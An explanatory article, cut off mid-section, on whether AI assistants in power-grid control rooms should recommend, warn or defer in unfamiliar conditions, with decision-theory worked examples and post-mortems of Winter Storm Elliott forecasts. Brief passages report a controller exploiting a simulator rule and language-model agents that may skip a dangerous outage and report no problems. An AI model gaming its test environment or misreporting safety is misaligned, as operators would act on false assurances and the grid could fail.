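# How an AI assistant in a grid control room should behave in conditions it has never seen

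## Grid control rooms, AI assistants and three possible responses

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers consume from second to second. People in control rooms work in shifts, day and night, to keep the two in balance. An *operator* is the certified person on shift, who may switch lines in and out of service, instruct power stations to raise or lower their output and, if nothing else works, cut off customers. An *AI assistant* is a system in the control room that forecasts, warns or recommends, while the operator decides.

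Assistants learn from past records or simulations, and a storm may resemble neither. *Unfamiliar conditions* are those unlike an assistant's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. In such conditions the assistant may be wrong while its display looks the same as usual, and the operator may have only minutes to decide whether to follow its advice. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the assistant should warn that its advice may be unreliable, hand the decision back to the operator, or keep making recommendations.

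### What operators do

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, balances supply and demand across about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, protective equipment starts to disconnect generators, which makes the shortage worse.

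Besides balancing supply and demand, a grid has to carry power within the limits of its lines. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues list thermal, voltage and stability limits in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. When a line carries more current than its thermal limit allows, it heats up and expands, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then shifts at once to the remaining lines, which can push another line over its limit and disconnect it too, starting a cascade.

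Operators guard against this with the *N-1 rule*, where N is the complete set of lines, transformers and generators. The grid must be able to lose any one of them without pushing the rest past their limits. The rule applies again after each loss, so an operator who has just lost a line has to adjust the weakened grid until it can survive another loss.

A standard shortcut for checking the N-1 rule is the line-outage distribution factor, the fraction of a lost line's power that reappears on another line. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a controller for a simulated grid. Suppose an ice storm has brought down three lines north of a city, ice is still building up, and two main lines remain. Line A carries 400 megawatts. Line B carries 600 and can carry 700. If the factor is 0.5, losing A would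 put 600 + 0.5 × 400 = 800 megawatts on B, 100 more than it can carry. Neither line is over its limit yet, but the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule.

The operator has several remedies. Switching reroutes power by opening or closing circuit breakers. It costs little because the breakers are already installed. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) contrasts its influence across the whole network with the more local effect of adjusting generation or demand. This wide influence is also a reason to use switching carefully in a damaged grid. *Redispatch* means ordering some power stations to produce more and others less, so that less power crosses the threatened line. Batteries can absorb or release power, and wind and solar farms can cut their output. The last resort is *load shedding*, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

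Which of these remain possible depends on how much time is left. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. In the simulated grid of Krame Kadurha and colleagues, a line may exceed its limit for three five-minute steps before protection trips it, but above double the limit it trips immediately. If a real line allowed the same fifteen minutes and a switching order took three minutes to carry out, the operator would have twelve minutes to choose it. A power station that needs two hours to start would come online too late to help.

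Operators still do much of the work of choosing a remedy manually. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from the French transmission company RTE, describes how operators use their experience to think of a remedy, test it in a simulation tool, and try another if it fails. They work across dozens of screens. An assistant that could shorten this search would be most useful in an emergency, but that is also when its training data are most likely to be inadequate.

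### Three kinds of assistant

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* describes demand forecasting as one of the earliest uses of machine learning in power systems. It is also the most established use today. A *statistical forecaster* learns from past examples with known answers, such as how much electricity customers used at a given temperature and hour. In August 2025, ERCOT named only two machine-learning tools that it was using, one that forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and one that spots anomalies in market prices. In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) still listed demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as typical applications, and reported that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back other uses.

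A forecaster fails in unfamiliar conditions by extending a pattern past the point where it holds. If the coldest evening in its records was −6 °C, it has to extrapolate demand at −15 °C from warmer evenings. An ice storm adds a worse problem, because customers whose lines are down consume nothing and the meters show demand falling. A forecaster that takes recent demand as an input may then predict the low demand of a mild night, even though thousands of cold houses are waiting to be reconnected.

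A *recommender* proposes actions. Many research versions use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid, is rewarded or penalised for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest rewards. After training, it scores the available actions for any grid state and ranks them by score. Some action always ranks first, even in a state so far from the training runs that the scores are meaningless. There are many such states. The test network that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used has 186 lines, so even with demand and wind held fixed, there are 17,205 possible pairs of lines out of service and just over a million possible triples.

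An action may also work in simulation only because of how someone wrote the simulator. Krame Kadurha and colleagues openly report an example from a 2026 competition in controlling a simulated grid. The simulator stages sudden outages as attacks on lines, and one of its rules cancels an attack on a region if any of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. Their controller therefore holds one line open in each of the three regions. Over 764 test runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of runs that the grid survived from 679 to 706. In a real storm, opening one line does not protect the others from ice, so the same policy would take three working lines out of service for no benefit.

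The team wrote that policy by hand and disclosed what it depends on. A program that learned by trial and error could arrive at the same trick without anyone choosing it, and might carry it unnoticed into a control room. The team's own controller did not end up relying on learning. The learned components they tried brought no detectable benefit, and a policy trained to pick actions directly did worse after training than before. They also report a more ordinary fault. On the competition's platform, the code kept using outage factors for the network's original layout even after lines had dropped out. In the ice-storm example, that would mean estimating the load on line B as if the three fallen lines were still standing. The code also simulated each candidate action as a second check.

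Recommenders of this kind seem to be the furthest from daily use. Mussi and colleagues found that grid engineers have only limited access to automated assistants of any sort. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes TenneT's GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions uses optimisation and presents several options instead of one.

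The newest kind of assistant is a *language model that calls grid-analysis software*. The operator asks a question in ordinary words. The model, which is trained on text to produce text, selects a tool, runs it and writes up the result. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026), like the earlier GridMind, uses a power-flow solver, a program that computes flows from the physics of the network, so the numbers in the answer come from a calculation rather than the model's guesses.

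This removes one source of error, but the language model still influences which case the solver receives, which outages are tested and what goes in the summary. If the model loads a record of the grid from before the storm, the solver will return a precise answer about the grid as it was then. According to Khuhro's account in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned at a 2026 panel that stale data lead directly to invalid answers, and that language models also invent data categories and ignore instructions. The model may also skip the one outage that matters and report no problems. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents with a hidden evaluator that recomputes the physics, and it deducts points specifically for calling a dangerous case safe.

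Language models have reached real control-room work faster than the recommenders have. At the California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States, a set of language-model agents reviews more than 500 requests each night to take equipment out of service the next day. Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system, reports that the review takes under eight minutes and that staff make the final decisions. One agent also raises alerts about critical outages as conditions change. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, a project member describes the aim as smoother operations, not prediction. This work is mostly paperwork, far from telling an operator which breaker to open in a storm. But the tools are moving toward live operations. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*,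 reported in July that the US Department of Energy is paying for tools that support operators in real time. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation on the national-laboratory project eGridGPT, lists extreme cases absent from an AI system's training among the hurdles to its use on the grid.

### Keep recommending, warn or defer

In the ice storm, three lines are down, and losing line A would put 800 megawatts on line B, 100 more than it can carry. The assistant proposes a switching action at a substation that would send some of the power by a longer route, and predicts that B would then carry 670 megawatts if A failed. No run in its training data had these three lines out of service at the same time.

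If the assistant *keeps recommending*, the operator sees the switching action and the figure of 670 in the same format as on any other evening. This is also what happens by default if nobody chooses a response, because the other two require a way to detect unfamiliar conditions.

To *warn* is to give the recommendation and say clearly that it may be unreliable here. A useful warning would be specific. For example, the assistant could say that the prediction of 670 megawatts comes from a model whose training data did not include these three outages together, and recommend a power-flow study before switching. The operator still has the proposal as a starting point, but must also decide, under time pressure, how far to discount it.

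To *defer* is to withhold the recommendation and leave the decision to the operator. The screen might still show line loadings and the N-1 violation without a proposed action, but it has to state that the assistant has deferred. Otherwise, the operator could take an empty panel to mean that no action is necessary and leave line B exposed.

Designers can combine warning or deferring with a *fallback*, a simpler or more conservative method that takes over when the assistant is judged unreliable. Here it might be a list of switching actions that engineers studied before the winter, or a simple instruction to reduce the flow towards the city by redispatch. A fallback also has limits, since the engineers who drew up the list may not have anticipated this storm either.

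### New to the model, or new to the operator

A storm that people call "unprecedented" may be new only to the model. For example, an assistant trained on the last five winters might have no ice storm in its data, while the operator on shift worked through one fifteen years ago and remembers which lines ice up first. Handing the decision back to the operator makes good sense in that case, provided there is time to use that experience.

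The conditions may instead be new only to the operator. For example, the assistant's training data might cover forty winters, while the operator qualified in spring. An assistant that deferred because ice storms are rare would withhold advice from the person who most needs it. According to Marot and colleagues, novices in unusual situations have to reason slowly and explicitly, their attention narrows, and they can miss important new information. Experts decide faster, but Marot and colleagues add that overconfidence can lead them to overlook the detail that makes a situation unusual.

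The hardest case is one that is new to both the assistant and the operator, and it is the most likely one in a record-breaking storm. The assistant's advice is then suspect, but the operator has no better alternative, and deferring to the operator does not supply the missing expertise. This case may become more common. According to Khuhro, the Electric Power Research Institute's Vikas Singhvi told the 2026 panel that operators now often have less experience of novel conditions than their predecessors did. Marot and colleagues warn that staff who rely on persuasive recommendations can gradually lose the skill to manage without them.

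A detector that compares tonight's measurements with the training data can show that conditions are new to the model, but not whether the operators on shift have seen them before. Conditions can also be new when each measurement is familiar. Each of the three fallen lines may have been out for maintenance before, on a windy day or a cold one, and only the combination is new.

### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

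An assistant that states its confidence helps the operator decide how much to rely on its advice, if that confidence is calibrated. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often the assistant is right. Of the recommendations made with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should be right.

An assistant's stated confidence can be accurate on average over a year but far too high during a rare event. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, each with 90 percent confidence. It makes 990 of them on ordinary days, and 895 of those are right. It makes the other 10 during an ice storm, and only 4 are right. In total, 899 of the 1,000 are right, which is nearly perfect calibration, but an operator who relied on the 90 percent figure during the storm was following advice that was wrong 6 times out of 10.

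Uncertainty about a prediction also has two sources. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the grid or the weather, so more data would not remove it. For example, if two neighbouring lines are equally iced, which one fails first depends on the next gust. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in the model's training data that more data could fill. If the training records stop at 10 millimetres of ice and the lines now carry 30, records of heavier storms could have reduced this uncertainty.

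Both kinds of uncertainty can produce the same number. An assistant may put the chance of losing line A in the next hour at 20 percent because the line failed on 100 of 500 similar nights, or because it extrapolated from a curve fitted to much milder nights. In the first case, the operator should believe the figure and prepare for the loss. Deferring would not help, because no human can predict the gust either. In the second case, the figure itself is in doubt, so a warning or a deferral would give the operator useful information.

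## Decision theory: when to recommend, warn or defer

Whether the assistant should recommend, warn or defer depends on how uncertain it is, how much harm a wrong action or a delay would cause, and how well the operator would do alone. Decision theory combines these into an expected loss for each response, found by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The assistant should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

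### The reject option

The simplest version of the problem leaves the operator out. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should abstain instead of answering. Researchers call this possibility the *reject option*. Let x stand for what the program observes, such as line loadings, outages and weather, and y for the right answer. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c(x). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in a compact form:

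abstain if max P(y | x) ≤ 1 − c(x); otherwise give the most probable answer

Here max P(y | x) is the probability that the most probable answer is right, so that answer is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). Since a wrong answer has a loss of 1, this is also the expected loss from giving the answer, and the assistant should abstain when c(x), the loss from abstaining, is no higher. If a wrong switching action has a loss of 100 and abstaining has a loss of 25, then c(x) = 25/100 = 0.25, and the assistant should recommend an action only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

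Some mistakes on a grid do more harm than others. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) sets out a general rule under which the program abstains when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose an assistant is 90 percent sure of a switching action, but a mistake would start a cascade with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 100, so the assistant should abstain if the loss from abstaining is only 25. If it is equally sure of a redispatch order, and a mistake would mean a loss of 50, the expected loss is 5 and it should recommend the order.

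A designer may find it hard to say how bad abstaining is compared with making an error, for example because lost supply and an operator's attention have no common unit. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The designer can cap the average loss from errors among the answers given and maximise the number of answers, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise that loss. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds a threshold. But both targets are averages, so an assistant can meet either one and still perform poorly during one storm, just as it can when it is well calibrated over a year.

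### Learning to defer

Most work on the reject option treats the cost of abstaining as a constant, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues note in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). In a control room it varies, because somebody still has to decide, and that person will do better in some cases than in others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replaced the constant with the loss that the human would incur on the same case. With s = 0 when the model answers and s = 1 when it defers, the loss on each case is:

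(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss

They called this approach *learning to defer* and proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is constant. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A reject option would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

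Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every mistake costs the same. If M is the human's answer and Y the right one, the rule is:

defer if max P(y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The model should defer when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case at hand. If consulting the human has drawbacks, the human must be more likely to be right by enough to make up for them. The human may also have information that the model lacks, such as what a repair crew has just reported by telephone.

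Mozannar and Sontag train a neural network to learn this rule, with one output for each possible answer and another for deferring. Training raises the score of the right answer and, whenever the human got that case right, the score for deferring. At the optimum, the network gives answer y a share of P(y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)) and deferring a share of P(M = Y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)). The denominators are the same, so picking the largest share reproduces the rule. The method needs examples of the human's decisions alongside the right answers. A control room could collect these on ordinary days and in training simulators, but it would have none from a storm unlike any before.

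The human's accuracy also changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the human's recent record and handles more cases itself when the human's accuracy drops. In an image-labelling test with simulated annotators, it raised the combined accuracy of human and machine by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a deferral rule that did not account for time.

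A grid operator near the end of a night shift may tire in the same way. But Mou and colleagues assume that only the human changes, and in an unprecedented storm the task changes too. Their system also measures the human's accuracy only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it cannot detect when the human has recovered. They warn that employers could use records of this accuracy to monitor individual workers, and that letting the system take over more cases reduces human oversight just when the system's own errors may matter.

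### An illustrative comparison

Neither the reject option nor learning to defer includes a warning, but the same method can be used to calculate a warning's expected loss. The following numbers are illustrative. A wrong action carries a loss of 100. In the emergency, the assistant's recommendation is right with probability p = 0.6, and the operator working alone is right with probability q = 0.8. Working alone takes longer, and the delay adds a loss of d. The time it takes to read a warning adds a loss of 2.

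If the assistant recommends an action without a warning and the operator follows it, the expected loss is 100(1 − p) = 40. The expected loss from deferring is 100(1 − q) + d = 20 + d. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a deferral penalty of the same form, with one term for the expert's errors and another for consulting the expert.

Deferring therefore has a lower expected loss than recommending without a warning only if 100(q − p) is greater than d. This means that handing the decision back helps only if the operator does better than the assistant in these conditions, and by enough to outweigh the delay. Here 100(q − p) is 20, so deferring is better if the loss from the delay is 5 and worse if it is 30.

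The cost of a warning depends on what the operator does with it. Let h be the probability that a warned operator accepts good advice, and r the probability that the operator rejects bad advice. An operator who rejects the advice works alone, which takes time and can still end in a mistake. The expected cost of warning is:

100 × (p(1 − h)(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − rq)) + d × (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r) + 2

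The first bracket is the chance of a wrong action. This happens if the operator rejects good advice and then makes a mistake, or if the advice is bad and the operator doesn't replace it with a right action. The second bracket is the chance that the operator rejects the advice and is delayed.

| Response | Cost if d = 5 | Cost if d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend without a warning | 40 | 40 |
| Defer | 25 | 50 |
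| Warn, with h = 0.8 and r = 0.7 | 24 | 34 |
| Warn, with h = 0.5 and r = 0.5 | 34.5 | 47 |

With h = 0.8 and r = 0.7, warning has the lowest loss in both columns. At d = 5, its loss is 16 lower than that of recommending without a warning. The operator rejects some bad advice, which reduces the loss by 21, but also rejects some good advice, which adds 3, and reading the warning adds 2.

With h = r = 0.5, warning never has the lowest expected loss. It is better to defer when there is time and to recommend without a warning when there is not. This operator accepts half of the good advice and half of the bad, so a warning has the same effect as choosing at random between following the assistant and working alone. Its expected loss is the average of those for the other two responses, plus 2. In general, a warning is worth giving only if operators accept good advice more often than bad, that is,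 if h + r > 1. Experiments with operators can measure h and r.

For simplicity, the comparison assumes that the operator always follows advice given without a warning, that all wrong actions do equal harm, and that an operator who rejects a recommendation then does as well as one who never saw it. It also treats d as fixed, although the harm from delay grows as a deadline approaches and differs between emergencies.

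The most questionable assumption is that the operator's errors are independent of the assistant's, so that q is 0.8 whether or not the assistant is right. A faulty sensor that shows line B carrying 600 megawatts when it is carrying 680 can mislead both of them. Suppose the operator is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but 90 percent of the time when the assistant is right and only 65 percent when it is wrong. With h = 0.8, r = 0.7 and d = 5, the expected loss from warning then rises from 24 to 27. The expected loss from deferring is 25, so deferring becomes the better choice. The operator may instead be right more often when the assistant is wrong, perhaps because the operator remembers an earlier ice storm. If the operator is right 70 percent of the time when the assistant is right and 95 percent when it is wrong, the expected loss from warning is only 21.

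Mou and colleagues tested a similar assumption, that annotators' mistakes do not depend on the image, which they had built into their simulated annotators. When they replayed three real annotators' answers instead, the gains were similar, at 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This gives some reassurance about labelling photographs, but less about control rooms, where one bad measurement can affect every screen.

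### Estimating the assistant's accuracy in an emergency

The main difficulty is that the comparison needs a value for p in the conditions where estimates of p are worst. Chow's rule is optimal only if it uses the true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues call it "not appropriate" when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they always are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer to reduce the damage from estimation errors. For example, a grid assistant might need 90 percent confidence to recommend switching but only 70 percent to recommend redispatch. But engineers would have to set these thresholds from past results, which don't exist for an unprecedented storm.

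An overconfident estimate can reverse the ranking of the three responses. The assistant in the earlier calibration example was 90 percent confident during the ice storm but right only 4 times in 10. With p = 0.9, d = 5, h = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the expected loss appears to be 10 for recommending without a warning, 11.25 for warning and 25 for deferring. With p = 0.4, the assistant's actual accuracy, the expected losses are 60, 32.5 and 25. An assistant that relied on its own confidence would therefore recommend without a warning, the response with the highest expected loss.

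The estimate of p does not have to be exact. With the same d, h and r, warning has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.58 and 0.88, so a designer who can place p in that range knows enough to choose. Warning when deferring would be better is also a fairly safe mistake in this example. At p = 0.4, the expected loss from warning is 7.5 higher than from deferring, while the expected loss from recommending without a warning is 35 higher.

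A detector for unfamiliar conditions can help, but it does not supply p. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot reliably pick the right answer even in familiar cases, from *novelty rejection*, where the case is too unlike the training data. Many common models learn how answers depend on inputs but not which inputs are usual. Such a model can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection, so its confidence may stay high in a new kind of storm.

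Engineers can add a separate novelty detector to an assistant without retraining it. The detector works independently of the assistant, so it cannot learn from the assistant's mistakes and might flag a record-breaking sunny afternoon on which all the recommendations are sound. When it flags a storm, it shows that the usual estimate of p is no longer supported, but the true value could still be 0.4 or 0.8.

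### Acting without a reliable estimate

One reply is to plan for the worst case instead of estimating probabilities. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, write this as:

min over θ of max over P in 𝒫(P₀) of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P

P₀ describes normal conditions, and 𝒫(P₀) is a set of plausible departures from them. The planner chooses the decision θ with the lowest worst-case expected cost C across this set. Operators already reason like this when they apply the N-1 rule, which guards against the loss of any single component, however unlikely.

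In the worked example, suppose we know only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.9. With d = 5, h = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the worst-case losses are 70 for recommending without a warning, 36.75 for warning and 25 for deferring, so the assistant should defer. These figures use q = 0.8, but the operator's accuracy in a new kind of storm is also uncertain. If q could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, the worst-case loss rises to 65 for deferring and 58.75 for warning, so the assistant should warn.

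Worst-case planning thus replaces estimating p with choosing a range. Dai and colleagues recommend basing its size on past periods of stress. That is sensible, but a record-breaking storm may fall outside that range, and a range wide enough to cover anything would make the assistant too cautious to be useful.

An independent physics check is more promising because it can raise p. In the ice storm, a power-flow solver can recalculate whether line B would carry 670 megawatts after the recommended switching. Suppose that of 100 recommendations, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and the check passes all the right ones and catches 32 of the wrong ones. Without using its stated confidence, the assistant shows the 68 that pass without a warning and defers on the rest. Averaged over all 100 cases, the 8 undetected errors add a loss of 8, and the 32 deferrals, at 25 each, add another 8. The total of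 16 is well below the 24 for warning every time, not counting the time the check takes.

The benefit disappears if the solver uses the wrong model of the grid. If that model still has the fallen lines in service and the solver catches only 8 of the 40 errors, the same policy has a loss of 34, and warning every time would have been better. A second AI model is a poor substitute for a solver. Dai and colleagues, writing about hospitals, call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard because the second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots. Even a good solver can't predict whether ice will stop a switch from moving, although it can calculate the flows after the switch opens.

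A third approach limits the assistant's authority using evidence other than its stated confidence. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, works this out for financial decisions. The action taken is a weighted mixture:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference comes from an independently validated method, and α, between 0 and 1, depends on measures such as the AI's track record and the consequences of error. Dixon proves that changing only the stated confidence leaves the best α unchanged. This follows almost directly from how he sets up the problem, so it is better read as a design requirement than a discovery. His simulations are more informative. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple policy that moved quickly towards the reference performed best of the six. His more elaborate policy performed best when the AI was unstable,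 improving or good.

The method does not carry over easily to a grid, for two reasons. First, Dixon's guarantee that the mixture is always permissible requires that anything between two permissible actions is also permissible. This is plausible for redispatch, where an order for 50 megawatts lies between orders for 0 and 100. But a circuit breaker is either open or closed, and combining parts of two switching plans could produce a layout that nobody has studied. Second, the warning may come too late. In Dixon's simulation of a failing AI, the warning signs appeared 398 steps before the bad outcomes, but an ice storm can take an assistant with an excellent record outside its training data in an hour.

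Limits that depend on the state of the grid can react faster. Dai and colleagues describe a sequence in which crossing a hard threshold narrows the permitted actions, repeated crossings switch the system to a conservative policy, and sustained high risk requires human authorisation. Before winter, a control room could set a rule that whenever three lines in one region are out together, every recommendation must pass a power-flow check and carry a warning. Such a rule needs no estimate of p, and engineers can audit it. It will produce some false alarms and miss dangers that nobody thought to include.

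### The case for continuing to recommend

Withholding a recommendation has consequences too. Madras and colleagues point out that somebody eventually has to decide every case, whether or not the model answers. If the assistant defers and the operator cannot find a remedy in time, line B remains exposed.

The operator may also be less prepared than the assistant. Suppose q is only 0.5, because the operator qualified recently and is dealing with dozens of alarms, while p is still 0.6, h is 0.8 and r is 0.7. At d = 5, the expected loss is 55 for deferring, 40 for recommending without a warning and 36 for warning. At d = 30, it is 80 for deferring, 40 for recommending without a warning and 46 for warning. The warning now does more harm than good, because every operator who rejects good advice begins a slow search that fails half the time. Even if p were only 0.4, the expected loss at d = 30 would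 be 60 with or without a warning, compared with 80 for deferring. An inexperienced operator would probably also be worse at telling good advice from bad, which would further weaken the case for a warning.

This is a serious argument against deferring automatically in unfamiliar conditions. But it does not justify carrying on as usual, because it depends on how the assistant and the operator compare in the emergency, and an assistant that outperforms operators on ordinary days may lose that advantage in a storm. Designers who want it to keep recommending without a warning need evidence from conditions as close to the emergency as they can simulate, with operators working under the same time pressure.

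When the assistant and the operator are both likely to do badly, a fallback may be better than either. Dai and colleagues argue that designers should plan the fallback in advance instead of leaving people to improvise. If a list of switching actions prepared before the winter were right 70 percent of the time and took no longer to use than a recommendation, its expected loss would be 30, lower than that of any other response at q = 0.5. The 70 percent would be an estimate too, but engineers could test the list against thousands of simulated outages before the storm.

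## Storm post-mortems: forecasts outside their historical data

Demand forecasting is the most established use of AI in control rooms, so forecasting models are more likely than other assistants to have encountered a storm unlike those in their training data. After the worst storms, grid companies and regulators publish investigations that compare the forecast with actual demand. Some also describe what staff thought of the forecast at the time. In several cases, staff had good reason to distrust the forecast before the storm arrived.

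### Winter Storm Elliott at PJM

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, forecast a peak of 126,968 megawatts for December 23, and demand reached 136,010. For December 24 it forecast 121,723 megawatts, and demand reached 131,113. The forecasts were 6.6 and 7.2 percent below actual demand. The usual target, according to S&P Global (2023), is an error of no more than 3 percent. The forecast and demand figures come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). S&P Global had earlier reported a peak of roughly 140,500 megawatts for December 23, with a percentage error inconsistent with that peak.

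PJM's forecast starts with weather predictions from three companies. Several models, each trained on three years of records, turn these into demand forecasts. PJM combines the forecasts into one and updates it every hour as new weather and demand figures arrive. Staff then adjust the next day's forecast by hand, using what they know about each model's biases. They take extra care with forecasts for holidays, when closed schools and businesses make the models less accurate.

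The training records ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included neither cold as severe as Elliott's nor a Saturday Christmas Eve, which had last occurred in 2016. In some areas the temperature fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours on December 23. The previous PJM record was a drop of 22 °F (12 °C) during the polar vortex of 2014, according to S&P Global. That cold spell also predated the training data, so an operator with nine years' experience had relevant knowledge that the data lacked. The lowest demand on December 24 was higher than the peak on any December 24 in the previous decade.

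The manual adjustments helped a little on the first day. On December 22, staff raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the increase it needed. For December 24, they started with a draft of 124,000 megawatts. While they were revising it on December 23, demand was running below the December 23 forecast. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day, so they lowered the draft by about 2,300 megawatts.

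More likely, the cold had not yet reached much of the region. PJM describes the front moving in throughout December 23, with demand low in the morning and climbing all day. The staff had a reason for their reading, since PJM's holiday forecasts had tended to be too high in earlier years and the team had changed its methods to correct for this. But they had based that correction on milder holidays. The staff's judgement relied on past data, as the models did, and it probably made the error larger.

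### What PJM's operators did about the uncertainty

On December 19, PJM's forecasting team warned the control room about blizzards and extreme cold, and it repeated the warning at daily meetings. According to PJM, the operators knew that the weather made the demand forecast uncertain. They kept using this forecast but arranged for more generation than it required, with about 158,000 megawatts available on December 23 to meet a forecast peak of 127,000. That margin was more than three times the forecast error.

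It was still barely adequate, because the cold also disabled power stations. PJM had expected 5 to 10 percent of generation to fail in bitter cold. By the morning of December 24, about 47,000 megawatts, or 24 percent, was unavailable. Owners reported 92 percent of the failures less than an hour ahead or after they had happened. PJM also called on customers who had agreed to cut their demand in an emergency. On December 23 it expected 4,336 megawatts of cuts and received about 1,100.

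PJM got through without load shedding, while two of its neighbours, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, had to cut customers off. The demand forecast therefore contributed to the emergency but was not its main cause. Three sources of information failed together: the demand forecast, the owners' reports of which stations could run, and the estimates of how far customers would cut back. This makes designing an assistant harder, because an operator who distrusted the forecast and fell back on the list of available power stations was relying on other information that the same cold had made wrong. The decision-theory comparison describes the same problem of shared errors, with a faulty sensor as the cause instead of the weather.

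The warning that PJM's operators received was also vague. They knew the forecast might be wrong but had no range for the error, so they had to guess how much extra generation to arrange. They arranged a generous amount, but might not have with a tighter fuel supply or a smaller fleet.

### The same storm on other grids

Forecasts for grids to the west and south were also wrong during Elliott. MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States, from Minnesota to Louisiana, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs it on the plains to the west. The table's PJM errors are calculated from PJM's own figures, and the rest come from S&P Global.

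| Grid | Day in December 2022 | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 23 | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% |
| PJM | 24 | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% |
| MISO | 23 | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.5% |
| ERCOT | 22 | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8% |
| ERCOT | 23 | – | 73,910 | 4% |
| SPP | During the storm | – | – | 9% |

Some errors were larger. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that one grid's forecast for December 23 was as much as 11.6 percent too low, according to Power Magazine.

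MISO's explanation is the most useful one for designing a detector. Its spokesman told S&P Global that no December day in its historical data came close to the temperatures expected for December 23. Someone could have checked that before the storm with only a weather forecast and an archive. The check could have justified a warning a day or more ahead, though it would not have improved MISO's forecast. For PJM, the same check would have had to cover combinations of conditions, because the holiday, the weekend and the speed of the temperature drop all mattered.

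SPP lacked data on how extreme wind chill affects demand, and its models may also have lowered their demand forecasts because of predicted snow and ice that never came. The first problem is a gap in the training data. The second would be an error in the weather forecast, which can make a demand forecast wrong even in conditions the training data covers well. A detector that compares the weather forecast with the training data would check for the first problem but could easily miss the second.

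New England is a rough comparison. Its grid operator, ISO New England, predicted peak demand almost exactly. A spokesman could not name a specific reason, but suggested that temperatures there were closer to normal, so its models had more relevant historical data. He also said that New Englanders rely less on electric heating. Either difference could explain the accurate forecast, so it is only weak evidence that unfamiliar temperatures caused the errors elsewhere.

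### ERCOT's backup forecast

ERCOT, the Texas grid company, switched to a fallback during Elliott, a sensible decision that still led to a poor forecast. On December 6, 2022, it had begun using an upgraded version of its main forecasting system, made by Itron. In the days before the storm, staff noticed that the forecasts looked wrong. The upgraded system was subtracting the usual holiday drop in electricity use twice.

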